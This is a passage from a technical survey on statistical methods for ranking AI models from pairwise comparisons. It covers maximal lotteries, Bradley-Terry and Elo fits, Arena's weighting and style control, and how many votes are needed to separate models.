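C is three times as likely as B, even though it is last under minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny and Borda and loses to B by seven prompts to two. This is because the probabilities describe a good mixture, not the merit of each system. A is the strongest single choice and only C beats it, so C protects the mixture against A, while B is useful only against C.

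A system's probability can even fall when it gains votes. Suppose the comparisons came from separate votes on each pair, and one voter switched from A to C. C's margin over A would grow from 1 to 3, but C's probability would fall from 3/9 to 3/11, because the larger margin increases B's probability. Maximal lotteries therefore violate monotonicity, and a developer could reasonably object to a leaderboard that used these probabilities as scores.

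In other respects lotteries do better than any ranking rule. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. A system and its clones only share the probability that the system would have had alone. If a lottery is maximal for both the coding prompts and the mathematics prompts, it is maximal for the two sets together, since adding two non-negative margins can't give a negative one. No rule that names a single winner can satisfy both this property and the Condorcet condition. A lottery is also quick to compute, because it is the solution of a linear program.

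Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose lotteries for training language models, which already choose their answers at random from a distribution. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of training methods, approximates a maximal lottery. A company that can send each request to a different system could also use a maximal lottery. A buyer who needs a single system can instead treat the systems with positive probability as a shortlist, which always lies within the Smith set and is sometimes smaller.

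Lanctot and colleagues (2023) turn lotteries into a ranking by computing a lottery, removing every system with positive probability, and repeating with the rest. Systems removed in the same round share a level, and their probabilities decide the order within it. In Example 2 this gives A, C, B, which agrees with only 12 of the 27 comparisons. It would be better to publish the levels and leave the systems within each level unordered.

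In 33,000 early Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, the method found a cycle of three models in the lower half of the table. It gave one of them a probability of 0.83 and the other two 0.08 each. But two of the three victories in that cycle were by a margin of 2 votes, so one voter changing sides would have turned either into a tie. A lottery computed from such small margins is much less precise than its probabilities suggest.

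### Lotteries for a mixed population

A maximal lottery can also change abruptly with the mix of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two language groups. In both groups, A beats B and B beats C, but A beats C among English speakers while C beats A among Spanish speakers. The winner of each comparison gets 80% of the group's votes.

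If slightly more than half of the voters are English speakers, A is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If slightly fewer than half are, C beats A by a tiny margin, and the lottery gives nearly 1/2 each to A and C. A leaderboard's mix of visitors could easily shift by that much in a week.

A robust lottery maximizes the worst result over a range of possible voter mixtures. In this example, if it has to work for either group alone, it chooses A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 and never C. It then wins at least 40% of comparisons against any rival in either group. Choosing A every time would win only 20% of comparisons against C among Spanish speakers, so the lottery includes B, which beats C in that group.

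Khalaf and colleagues split votes from LMArena by the language of the prompt. On the combined votes, the maximal lottery gave probability 1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery divided the probability between that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. On held-out votes, the robust lottery's win rate fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the maximal lottery.

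The evaluator still has to decide which groups count. The LMArena data identified visitors only by the language of their prompts, so this lottery protects speakers of a minority language but not other groups, such as people who write code. Robust lotteries also lose the guarantee about combining sets of prompts. Because they focus on the worst case, a small group with noisy results can have a large influence unless the evaluator limits how far the mixture may move from the observed one.

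### Rankings that represent minorities

Robust lotteries need to know which group each voter belongs to. Without that information, the comparison table may hide a divided population completely. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, demonstrate this with two profiles of six systems. In the first, 60% of users have the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F and the other 40% have exactly the reverse. In the second, each of these ten rankings belongs to 10% of users:

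- ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC
- ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB

The two profiles have identical comparison tables, in which the system earlier in the alphabet wins each of the 15 pairs by 60% to 40%. Borda's rule, the Bradley-Terry model and all five Condorcet rules must therefore give the same result for both profiles, and the evaluator would see no cycle to suggest that anything is unusual.

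Suppose users try the top three systems and keep the one they like best. In the first profile, 40% of users must choose among the three systems they like least. In the second, every user's favourite is A, B or C.

Haghtalab and colleagues exclude such results with a condition called local stability. The top *k* systems are locally stable if no system outside them is preferred to all of them by more than 1/*k* of users. In the first profile, 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, which is more than one third, so the top three are not stable. Moving F to second place would solve the problem, but F would then rank above four systems that each beat it by 60% to 40%, which most readers would not expect.

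The algorithm builds the list in rounds. It chooses a few systems that suit many users, then chooses the next systems for the users whom those serve badly. The proven guarantee is weak. An excluded system can have the support of roughly 16/*k* of users instead of 1/*k*, or about 64/*k* when the algorithm produces a full ranking. Both fractions exceed 1 when *k* = 10, so the guarantee is meaningless for a top ten.

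The algorithm did much better in simulation. The simulation used 20 leading models from LMArena and users whose rankings clustered around the Bradley-Terry order for one of 20 prompt categories. When users stayed close to their category's order, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. The new rankings were stable at every length. But each simulated user had one fixed ranking, and the clusters were built in, so the result doesn't show how many real visitors a current leaderboard serves badly.

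Finding that out would take a different kind of data. The algorithm requires several comparisons from the same user, with each pair chosen based on that user's earlier answers, so it can't run on votes a site has already collected.

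## Bradley-Terry scores when comparisons are uneven or missing

Public sites usually collect votes unevenly. New systems have few votes, retired systems gain no more, and some pairs have never been compared. A system's win rate then depends partly on which systems it was compared with.

Suppose visitors have voted on A against B and on B against C, but never on A against C:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
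|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 80 | 20 |
| A against C | 0 | 0 |

A has won 60 of its 100 comparisons and B has won 120 of its 200, so both have a 60% win rate. But all of A's wins came against B, while two thirds of B's wins came against C, a much weaker system. Ranking by total wins would be even worse than ranking by win rate, since B has twice as many wins as A only because it was compared twice as often.

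### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the strength of opponents. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. Each system *i* has a strength *uᵢ*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

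Two equally strong systems each win half the time. Only differences in strength affect the win probabilities, so the evaluator can add the same number to every strength without changing them. Evaluators usually choose that number so that the strengths sum to zero.

To fit the model, the evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If *i* beat *j* in *wᵢⱼ* of their *nᵢⱼ* comparisons, the logarithm of that probability is the sum of *wᵢⱼ* ln *pᵢⱼ* over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to *uᵢ* is Σⱼ (*wᵢⱼ* − *nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ*), which must be zero at the maximum. Writing *Wᵢ* for the total wins of system *i*, this gives one equation per system:

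*Wᵢ* = Σⱼ *nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ*

Each system's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. For A, the equation is 60 = 100*p*, so A's chance of beating B is 0.6 and A is ahead of B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. For C, it is 20 = 100*q*, so C's chance of beating B is 0.2 and B is ahead of C by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. B's equation then holds automatically. The ranking is A, B, C, and A and B are no longer tied.

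Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A's lead over B is 400 log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. That would be a large gap near the top of Arena. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model beat the 20th-ranked model 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 points.

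The model also predicts the result of a comparison that nobody made. A's odds against C are 1.5 × 4 = 6, so A should win 86% of the time. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, warns that the fixed curve from strengths to win rates may be wrong, and proposes learning it from the data too. Here the choice of curve matters little, since one based on the normal distribution also gives 86%. An unusually bad record for A against C would matter much more. If C beat A nine times in ten, the three systems would form a cycle, and with 100 comparisons for every pair, A would have the lowest win rate of the three, at 35%.

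### When the scores are finite

If a system has won every comparison, raising its strength always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite and unique scores exist exactly when every way of dividing the systems into two groups gives each group at least one win over the other. Yamasaki explains that this condition fails if a system has won every comparison, or if the systems can be divided into two groups that have never been compared with each other.

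The condition doesn't require every pair of systems to be compared directly, so the case above satisfies it. Example 1 also satisfies it. B beats C on all five prompts, but C beats A on two and A beats B on three, which is enough to keep the scores finite.

When the condition fails, evaluators often add a penalty for large strengths. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard where users compare analyses by data science agents, uses such a penalty. A penalty is reasonable for a new system that has won all five of its comparisons, but if two groups of systems have never been compared with each other, it is better to rank them separately. A penalty on the squares of the strengths makes each group's average strength zero, so a combined ranking would assume, without evidence from the comparisons, that the two groups are equally good on average.

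### Elo updates and a fit to all the votes

The Elo system, which Arena used before it switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, predicts results with the same curve but updates the ratings after every comparison. A system's new rating is its old rating plus *k*(*S* − *p*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *p* is the predicted chance of winning, and *k* sets the size of each update.

Suppose A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1000, with *k* = 32. A wins the first comparison, which moves the ratings to 1016 and 984. Then B wins. Because A was the favourite, it loses 17.5 points, and B finishes ahead by 1001.5 to 998.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to both results gives A and B equal scores in either order.

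*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes the fact that online ratings never converge as both a benefit and a drawback, because the ratings keep adapting if the thing they measure changes. Chess players change over their careers, but Roland Daynauth, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* that AI models mostly don't change between releases. An evaluator who has all the votes therefore has little reason to let the order of the votes affect the ranking.

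### Equal numbers of comparisons give Borda's order

Suppose every pair of systems has met *n* times and the fitted strengths are finite. The equation for system *i* is then

*Wᵢ* = *n* Σ σ(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*), summing over every *j* except *i*.

Now add *n*/2 to both sides, as if each system had also met itself *n* times and won half. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the extra term completes the sum:

*Wᵢ* + *n*/2 = *n* Σ σ(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*), summing over every *j*.

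The right-hand side is a function *F*(*x*) = *n* Σ σ(*x* − *uⱼ*), evaluated at *x* = *uᵢ*. This function is the same for every system and increases with *x*, so one system has more wins than another exactly when its fitted strength is higher. Since *Wᵢ* is the Borda score, Bradley-Terry and Borda rank the systems identically. Hays and colleagues give a longer proof of this result and credit it to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

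In Example 1, the Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks B first, as Borda's rule does, and puts it 53 points ahead of A, the Condorcet winner. It gives B a 58% chance of beating A, but B lost to A on three of the five prompts. In Example 2, the fit gives A and B the same score, although A beat B by 6 to 3.

More votes in the same proportions would not change either result. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model describes them with only 19 free numbers. Fang and colleagues note that no set of strengths can reproduce a cycle. Example 1 shows that the model can fit results badly even when they contain no cycle.

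### When some pairs meet more often

If the numbers of comparisons differ, each system has its own version of *F* and the proof no longer works. But when the model is correct, extra comparisons of one pair make some strength estimates more precise without changing the values they approach as votes accumulate.

When the model is wrong, how often each pair is compared affects the ranking itself. Suppose that A and B in Example 1 meet ten times as often, with results in the same proportions. A now beats B by 30 to 20, while A still beats C by 3 to 2 and B still beats C by 5 to 0. The A–B results now make up most of the data, so the fit has to match them more closely, and A moves from 53 points behind B to 54 points ahead even though nobody's preferences have changed.

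This is a practical problem because many sites choose pairs based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, say sites do this to separate systems with similar scores, assess new systems quickly, and show visitors good answers. They warn that two sites with different policies for choosing pairs could reach different rankings from the same population, however many votes each collected.

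The proposed remedy is to divide each vote by the probability that the site would choose that pair. In the modified Example 1, each A–B vote would then count a tenth as much as the others, which would restore Borda's order, with B leading by 53 points again. An evaluator who thinks A should win Example 1 needs a Condorcet rule, because better sampling won't make A win.

Weighting also makes the scores noisier, since a few votes on a rarely shown pair can have a large effect. Sargent and colleagues try to reduce this noise with an LLM judge, which predicts people's preferences on many prompts that nobody has rated. Their method uses the human votes to estimate the judge's bias, then subtracts it. If the judge is uninformative, its weight shrinks towards zero. In simulations the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. However, the site must still show people some comparisons of every pair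 unless the judge is perfect.

### Three alternatives

**HodgeRank**, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published in 2011, fits scores to the margins by least squares. Let *yᵢⱼ* be the margin of *i* over *j* divided by their number of comparisons. HodgeRank chooses the scores *s* that minimize

Σ *nᵢⱼ*(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ* − *yᵢⱼ*)², summing over the pairs that have met.

When all pairs have met equally often, HodgeRank gives each system a score proportional to the sum of its margins, so it ranks the systems in the same order as Borda. An undefeated system gets a finite score as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the systems. But HodgeRank can predict impossible margins. If A beats B by 90 to 10 and B beats C by 90 to 10, it adds the two 80% margins and predicts that A will beat C by 160% of their comparisons.

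HodgeRank measures how cyclic the data are by the share of the squared margins that the scores can't explain. In Example 2, the margins around the cycle are 3, 5 and 1. The best-fitting scores give differences of 0, 2 and −2, which leaves 3 unexplained on every step. The squares of the unexplained parts add up to 27 and the squares of the margins to 35, so the share is 77%. In Example 1 it is 31%, although the majority relation is a perfect ranking. A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 5, so A would lead C by 6 if margins added up, but A's actual lead is 1. The measure therefore detects inconsistent margins as well as majority cycles.

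**Rank Centrality** scores systems using a random walk between them. At each step, the walker picks each possible rival with the same fixed probability and moves there with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins against the current system. Otherwise, the walker stays put. In the long run, it spends the most time at the strongest systems. In the case at the start of this section, the times spent at A, B and C are in the ratio 6:4:1, which exactly matches the Bradley-Terry odds. Because the method uses shares of wins, a pair with 50 votes counts no more than a pair with five. This protects the ranking from uneven sampling but gives noisy results too much influence.

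**Borda with missing scores** is a method for benchmarks where some systems lack results on some tasks. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues proposed it in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023). For each task, the method averages each system's Borda points over every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. If A beats B on a task and C has no score, the possible rankings are CAB, ACB and ABC. A gets 5/3 points on average, C gets 1 and B gets 1/3.

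A missing system receives the average number of points. This rule is reasonable if results are missing at random, but it rewards a weak system for skipping a task and penalizes a strong one. It also doesn't correct for the strength of opponents. If each vote in the opening case counts as a task with one system missing, B gets 227 points, A gets 213 and C gets 160.

The table shows how the methods rank the systems in three of the cases above, using only the pairwise votes.

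| Method | A and C never meet | Example 1 | Example 1 with ten times the A–B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | A and B tie, then C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Bradley-Terry | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Bradley-Terry, pairs weighted equally | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| HodgeRank | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Rank Centrality | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Borda with missing scores | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |

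### What Arena runs

Arena, the largest public leaderboard based on people's preferences, fits a Bradley-Terry model with several additions. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that the site usually picks publicly available models with equal probability, but adjusts the probabilities to improve the leaderboard or visitors' experience. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes.

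According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its Bradley-Terry fit has, since July 2025, weighted each vote inversely to how often that kind of comparison appears. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) attributes the idea to the earlier *Chatbot Arena* paper. Arena states that the weights keep its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. This holds for pairs that the site has some chance of showing. But weights cannot replace votes on a pair that never met, such as a new model and one that retired the year before, so the ranking of those pairs depends on the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. If all pairs have met and count equally, a plain Bradley-Terry fit with these weights would give the same order as Borda.

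The second addition is style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, tested whether some models ranked highly because of how their answers looked. The fit includes extra terms for differences between the two answers:

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *x*₁ might be the difference in length, and the fit estimates *b*₁ along with the strengths. Arena also included the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, *b*₁ is positive, and a model that writes long answers gets less credit for its wins. The ranking changed when LMSYS added these terms.

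A style-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. It is harder to interpret when style and quality are correlated, since an answer may be long because it is complete. Arena acknowledged a similar problem with its later control for positive tone, which might be correlated with better answers. Style also affects votes differently across tasks. After finding such a difference in search, Arena made the model without style control the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025.

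The same technique can correct for the way a site collects votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Visitors in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena began counting these votes in May and added a term for each bias.

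Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score and a range of possible ranks for each model. It used to compute the intervals by resampling the votes, but now uses a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation. The weights made the intervals wider, and some are very wide. Sargent and colleagues found that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

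These intervals measure uncertainty due to the limited number of votes. They don't show whether a single strength per system describes people's preferences well.

### Four rating methods on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method that resembles Rank Centrality. Glicko extends Elo with a measure of how uncertain each rating is. The Arena data had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. A second dataset, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

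In one test, the researchers took every case where one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept the three in that order. In the other, they fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and predicted the rest. The F1 score measures how closely the predicted numbers of wins matched the actual numbers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Chains kept in order, Arena | Chains kept in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
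|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The methods agreed much more closely when comparisons were balanced. The correlation between the Bradley-Terry ranking and the ranking by win rate was 0.98 on SLAM and 0.91 on Arena, as we would expect from the proof. The chain test favours any method that follows the majority relation. The study did not include a Condorcet rule, which would keep every chain in order if there were no cycles.

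Elo's better predictions on the Arena data are puzzling, because Elo and Bradley-Terry turn ratings into predictions with the same curve, and Bradley-Terry ratings are the ones that best fit the training votes. With about 184,000 training votes and only 57 models, Bradley-Terry should predict new votes from the same source at least about as well as Elo. Daynauth and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry overestimates models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But maximum-likelihood fitting makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins in the training data. The difference therefore probably comes from the F1 score or from details of the fitting, and is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry.

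The evidence against Elo's stability is stronger. Its accuracy varied a lot with the choice of *k*. On SLAM, two runs that each averaged over 10,000 random orders of the votes ranked the same two models differently, even though averaging is supposed to remove the effect of order. The researchers advise against using Elo for language models.

The study recommends Bradley-Terry for balanced data and Glicko for large, uneven datasets, because Glicko accounts for the greater uncertainty about models with few comparisons. But Glicko also updates its ratings as results arrive, which suits players whose strength changes. For a fixed set of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty and confidence intervals accounts for uncertainty similarly, and its results don't depend on the order of the votes. The study did not test this approach.

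## How many comparisons are enough and which rules withstand noise

A leaderboard's confidence intervals narrow as votes accumulate, but more votes reduce only some of the uncertainty in a ranking. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons. The lead could be luck, and several hundred more votes would probably show whether it is. The judge may choose differently if asked again. Repeated judgments average out random changes of mind, but not a steady preference for longer answers. The prompts may happen to suit A, which only new prompts can reveal. Or the voters may really disagree, with 40% preferring B.

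A comparison table doesn't show whether voters disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. A 60–40 split between A and B could come from voters who each choose A 60% of the time, or from a population in which 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. An evaluator could tell these apart by showing each voter the same two answers twice. Inconsistent voters would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while voters with fixed preferences always would. If the voters have fixed preferences, collecting more votes only measures the sizes of the two groups more precisely.

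### Votes needed for one pair

Suppose A has a true chance of 1/2 + δ of winning each comparison, and the comparisons are independent. After *n* comparisons, A lacks a majority only if its share of wins is at least δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent results can fall that far short:

P(A has no majority) ≤ e^(−2*n*δ²)

The right-hand side equals 5% when *n* is ln 20/(2δ²), or about 1.5/δ². If A wins 60% of the time, δ is 0.1 and 150 comparisons are enough. If A wins 52% of the time, δ is one fifth as large and it takes 3,745 comparisons, about 25 times as many.

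This bound is cautious. A's share of wins roughly follows a normal distribution with mean *p* = 1/2 + δ and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so A has about a 5% chance of winning less than half the comparisons when *n* = 1.645²*p*(1 − *p*)/δ². That is about 1,690 comparisons for a 52–48 split and 65 for 60–40.

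Both calculations assume that the evaluator will publish whichever system is ahead. Showing that the lead is not due to chance takes more votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses *n* ≈ 2.63/δ², where *n* is the number of votes and δ is the leading system's share of the votes minus one half. This gives a 90% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. By this formula, a 60–40 split needs 263 votes and a 52–48 split needs 6,575.

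Inconsistent judges raise these numbers. If a judge answers at random 30% of the time, a true 60–40 split looks like 57–43, and Hoeffding's bound rises from 150 votes to 306. Bias is worse because more votes make the wrong result look more certain. If a judge's preference for long answers lowers A's share by five percentage points, a true 52–48 lead becomes a 47–53 deficit.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. Votes for the median pair split 82–18, a difference that 26 votes can usually detect. But six pairs were closer than 60–40, and the typical one of these needed 506 votes.

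The gaps at the top of Arena are now much smaller. Hays and colleagues reported that the first model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a difference that would take about 410 votes to detect. If the twenty models were evenly spaced, the higher-ranked of two neighbours would win 50.4% of the time, and telling them apart would take about 146,000 direct votes. The Bradley-Terry model also uses each system's results against the others to compare a pair. If all twenty systems met equally often and the Bradley-Terry model were correct, each pair would need about a tenth as many votes. That is still far more than most evaluators can collect, so neighbouring ranks near the top often mean little.

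Lee suggests planning a study by running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate δ. If one system wins 28 of 50, the estimate is 0.06 and the formula gives 731 votes. But the 95% confidence interval for that system's win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't show which system is ahead. It would be safer to decide what difference would matter to a user and collect enough votes to detect it.

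### Getting every pair right

With *m* systems, the evaluator has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 chances to get a majority wrong. To keep the chance of any error below 5%, it is enough to divide the 5% equally among the pairs. Hoeffding's bound then gives

*n* = ln(20 × number of pairs)/(2δ²)

comparisons per pair, where δ is the margin of the closest pair.

| Systems | Pairs | Comparisons per pair, closest pair 60–40 | Comparisons per pair, closest pair 52–48 | Total, closest pair 52–48 |
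|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 205 | 5,118 | about 15,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 413 | 10,304 | about 2 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 576 | 14,379 | about 71 million |

The number of comparisons needed per pair grows slowly with *m*, but the number of pairs grows with the square of *m*. An automatic benchmark can avoid much of this work by ranking every system on the same prompts. With 20 systems, 10,304 prompts would supply all two million comparisons, because the bound requires independence between prompts but not between pairs.

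A buyer who only needs to check that one system, chosen in advance, beats the other 19 can do so with about 141,000 comparisons under the same assumptions.

### More votes or more prompts?

So far, each comparison has used a new prompt. Suppose instead that an evaluator collects *r* votes on each of *k* prompts. The variance of A's share of wins is then

τ²/*k* + ω²/(*kr*)

Here τ² measures how much A's chance of winning varies between prompts, and ω² is the average variance of a single vote on a given prompt. More votes per prompt shrink only the second term.

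On MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, Lee estimated the variance between prompts at 0.066 for a typical pair of models. With 80 such prompts, the standard error would stay above 2.8 percentage points however many people voted. Identifying a 52–48 majority correctly 95% of the time would take about 450 prompts, even with unlimited votes on each. These limits apply if the prompts represent a wider range of questions. If users care only about those 80 prompts, extra votes are enough.

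Lee argues that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench need fewer votes because their prompts separate models more consistently. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied more between prompts on Arena, with about 1.5 times the variance. But Lee also found that Arena's visitors hardly ever repeat a prompt. With one vote per prompt, a model's win rate on that prompt is either 0 or 1, so the Arena figure includes the randomness of individual votes. MT-Bench's median pair also had a smaller margin, about 79–21 compared with 82–18 on Arena, although the two samples contained different pairs.

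Choosing which kinds of prompt to collect votes on may not help much. Lee proves that if the difference between two systems is spread across many kinds of prompt, no allocation of votes does much better than following the natural mix. But the theorem is about detecting whether the systems differ on at least one kind of prompt. If A is better at coding and B at translation, a test could easily detect a difference even if the overall vote was tied.

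Votes can also be correlated because they come from the same judge. If any two votes have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of *n* votes is (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where σ² is the variance of one vote. This never falls below ρσ², so the average of any number of correlated votes is at most as precise as the average of 1/ρ independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.001, the limit is 1,000 independent votes, which is too few to detect a 55–45 split by Lee's standard.

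### Voting rules as estimates of a true order

Condorcet treated votes as evidence of a correct answer. Suppose the systems have one true order, and each comparison agrees with it with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. If the comparisons are independent and a ranking agrees with *a* of the *N* comparisons, the probability of the observed results under that ranking is

*pᵃ*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − *a*)

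Since *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, this probability rises with every extra agreement. Kemeny's ranking has the most agreements, so it makes the results most probable and is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate. Peyton Young gave this justification of Kemeny's rule in 1988.

In Example 2, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 17 of the 27 comparisons and B, C, A agrees with 15. If each comparison has a 60% chance of being right, the results are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as probable under the first ranking as under the second. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, A, B, C now has a 47% chance of being correct. Kemeny's rule finds the most likely order, but that order can still have less than a 50% chance of being correct.

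The most likely order doesn't always begin with the system most likely to be best. In Example 1, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 comparisons, while B, A, C agrees with 10 and B, C, A with 9, so Kemeny's rule chooses A, B, C. But B leads the other two rankings, and the chance that B is best is the sum of their probabilities. B is more likely than A to be the best system if each comparison is right less than about 59% of the time, and A is more likely above that.

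Young noticed that when comparisons are only slightly better than coin flips, the system most likely to be best is the Borda winner. An evaluator choosing between Borda and Condorcet methods can therefore consider how reliable each comparison is. This reasoning applies only if there is a true order to find. If the voters simply have different tastes, calling the minority's votes errors assumes such an order without justifying it.

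Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked in 2005 which other rules are maximum likelihood estimates under some model of independent voters. Borda's rule and all other rules that give fixed points for each place are. For Borda, suppose a voter's ranking is twice as likely for each place higher it puts the true best system. With three systems, the best one then comes first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. If we assume a given system is best, multiplying these probabilities over all voters gives 2 to the power of its Borda score, times a constant that is the same for every system. The Borda winner is therefore the most likely best system.

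Copeland's rule, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule cannot be justified as the best estimate of a true order from independent votes. If voters are independent, the probabilities for two groups multiply, so an order that is most likely for each group must also be most likely for both together. This property is called reinforcement for whole rankings, and all four rules violate it. An evaluator can still choose one of them for its resistance to clones.

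A noise model also has to fit the data. Kemeny's model assumes that judges separate two nearly equal systems as reliably as they separate the best from the worst. That assumption is clearly wrong for Lee's Arena pairs, whose vote splits ranged from nearly even to more lopsided than 82–18. The Bradley-Terry model allows closer systems to produce closer votes, but it can't represent a true cycle.

### What counting wins can recover

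Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright showed that Borda's rule can rank systems reliably without the Bradley-Terry model or any other assumption about how the win probabilities are related. They call it Copeland counting, but it counts every comparison won, as Borda's rule does. With *m* systems and about *n* comparisons per pair, the method recovers the order of the true mean win rates with high probability if neighbouring rates differ by more than a constant times √(ln *m*/(*mn*)). No method can reliably recover that order when the gaps are much smaller, so counting wins is within a constant factor of the best possible.

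The factor *m* in the denominator appears because every comparison a system takes part in helps to estimate its win rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a concrete version. If every two systems' mean win rates differ by at least Δ, then

*n* = *m* ln(20 × number of pairs)/((*m* − 1)²Δ²)

comparisons per pair are enough to put all *m* systems in Borda order 95% of the time. For 20 systems with gaps of two percentage points, that is 1,142 per pair, or about 217,000 in total. Getting all 190 majorities right when the closest pair splits 52–48 took two million by the same kind of bound.

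This efficiency doesn't help an evaluator who wants the Condorcet order, because more data can make Borda's rule more likely to return a different one. Suppose the results of Example 1 are the true rates, so that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B always beats C. The mean win rates are then 70% for B and 60% for A. For a reliability of at least 95%, 150 independent comparisons per pair are enough for the majority to favour A over B, and 225 are enough for Borda's rule to rank B above A.

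The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of rule. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known values and measured how closely each method's scores correlated with those values. With about 550 randomly chosen comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better than Borda, as we would expect when some items face stronger opponents than others. But when Borda was given comparisons between every pair of items, Bradley-Terry needed about 20,000 random comparisons to match it. Borda's advantage there came mainly from balanced pairing, because the two methods give the same order when all pairs are compared equally often.

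The most efficient method at small and medium budgets chose pairs whose results were hard to predict from earlier rounds. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. But each simulated item had a single true value. If real votes contain cycles, comparing close pairs more often can change the ranking as well as its precision.

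### One attempt or eighty

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a benchmark result can change even if the questions and the grader stay the same. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* measured this by giving 20 models 80 attempts at each question from four 30-question mathematics competitions. On one competition, a single model's accuracy ranged from 27% to 80% across attempts.

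The study then compared 72 ranking methods against a reference ranking based on the models' average accuracy over all attempts. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. With all 80 attempts, the average agreement was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the competition, and 19 to 34 methods matched the reference exactly.

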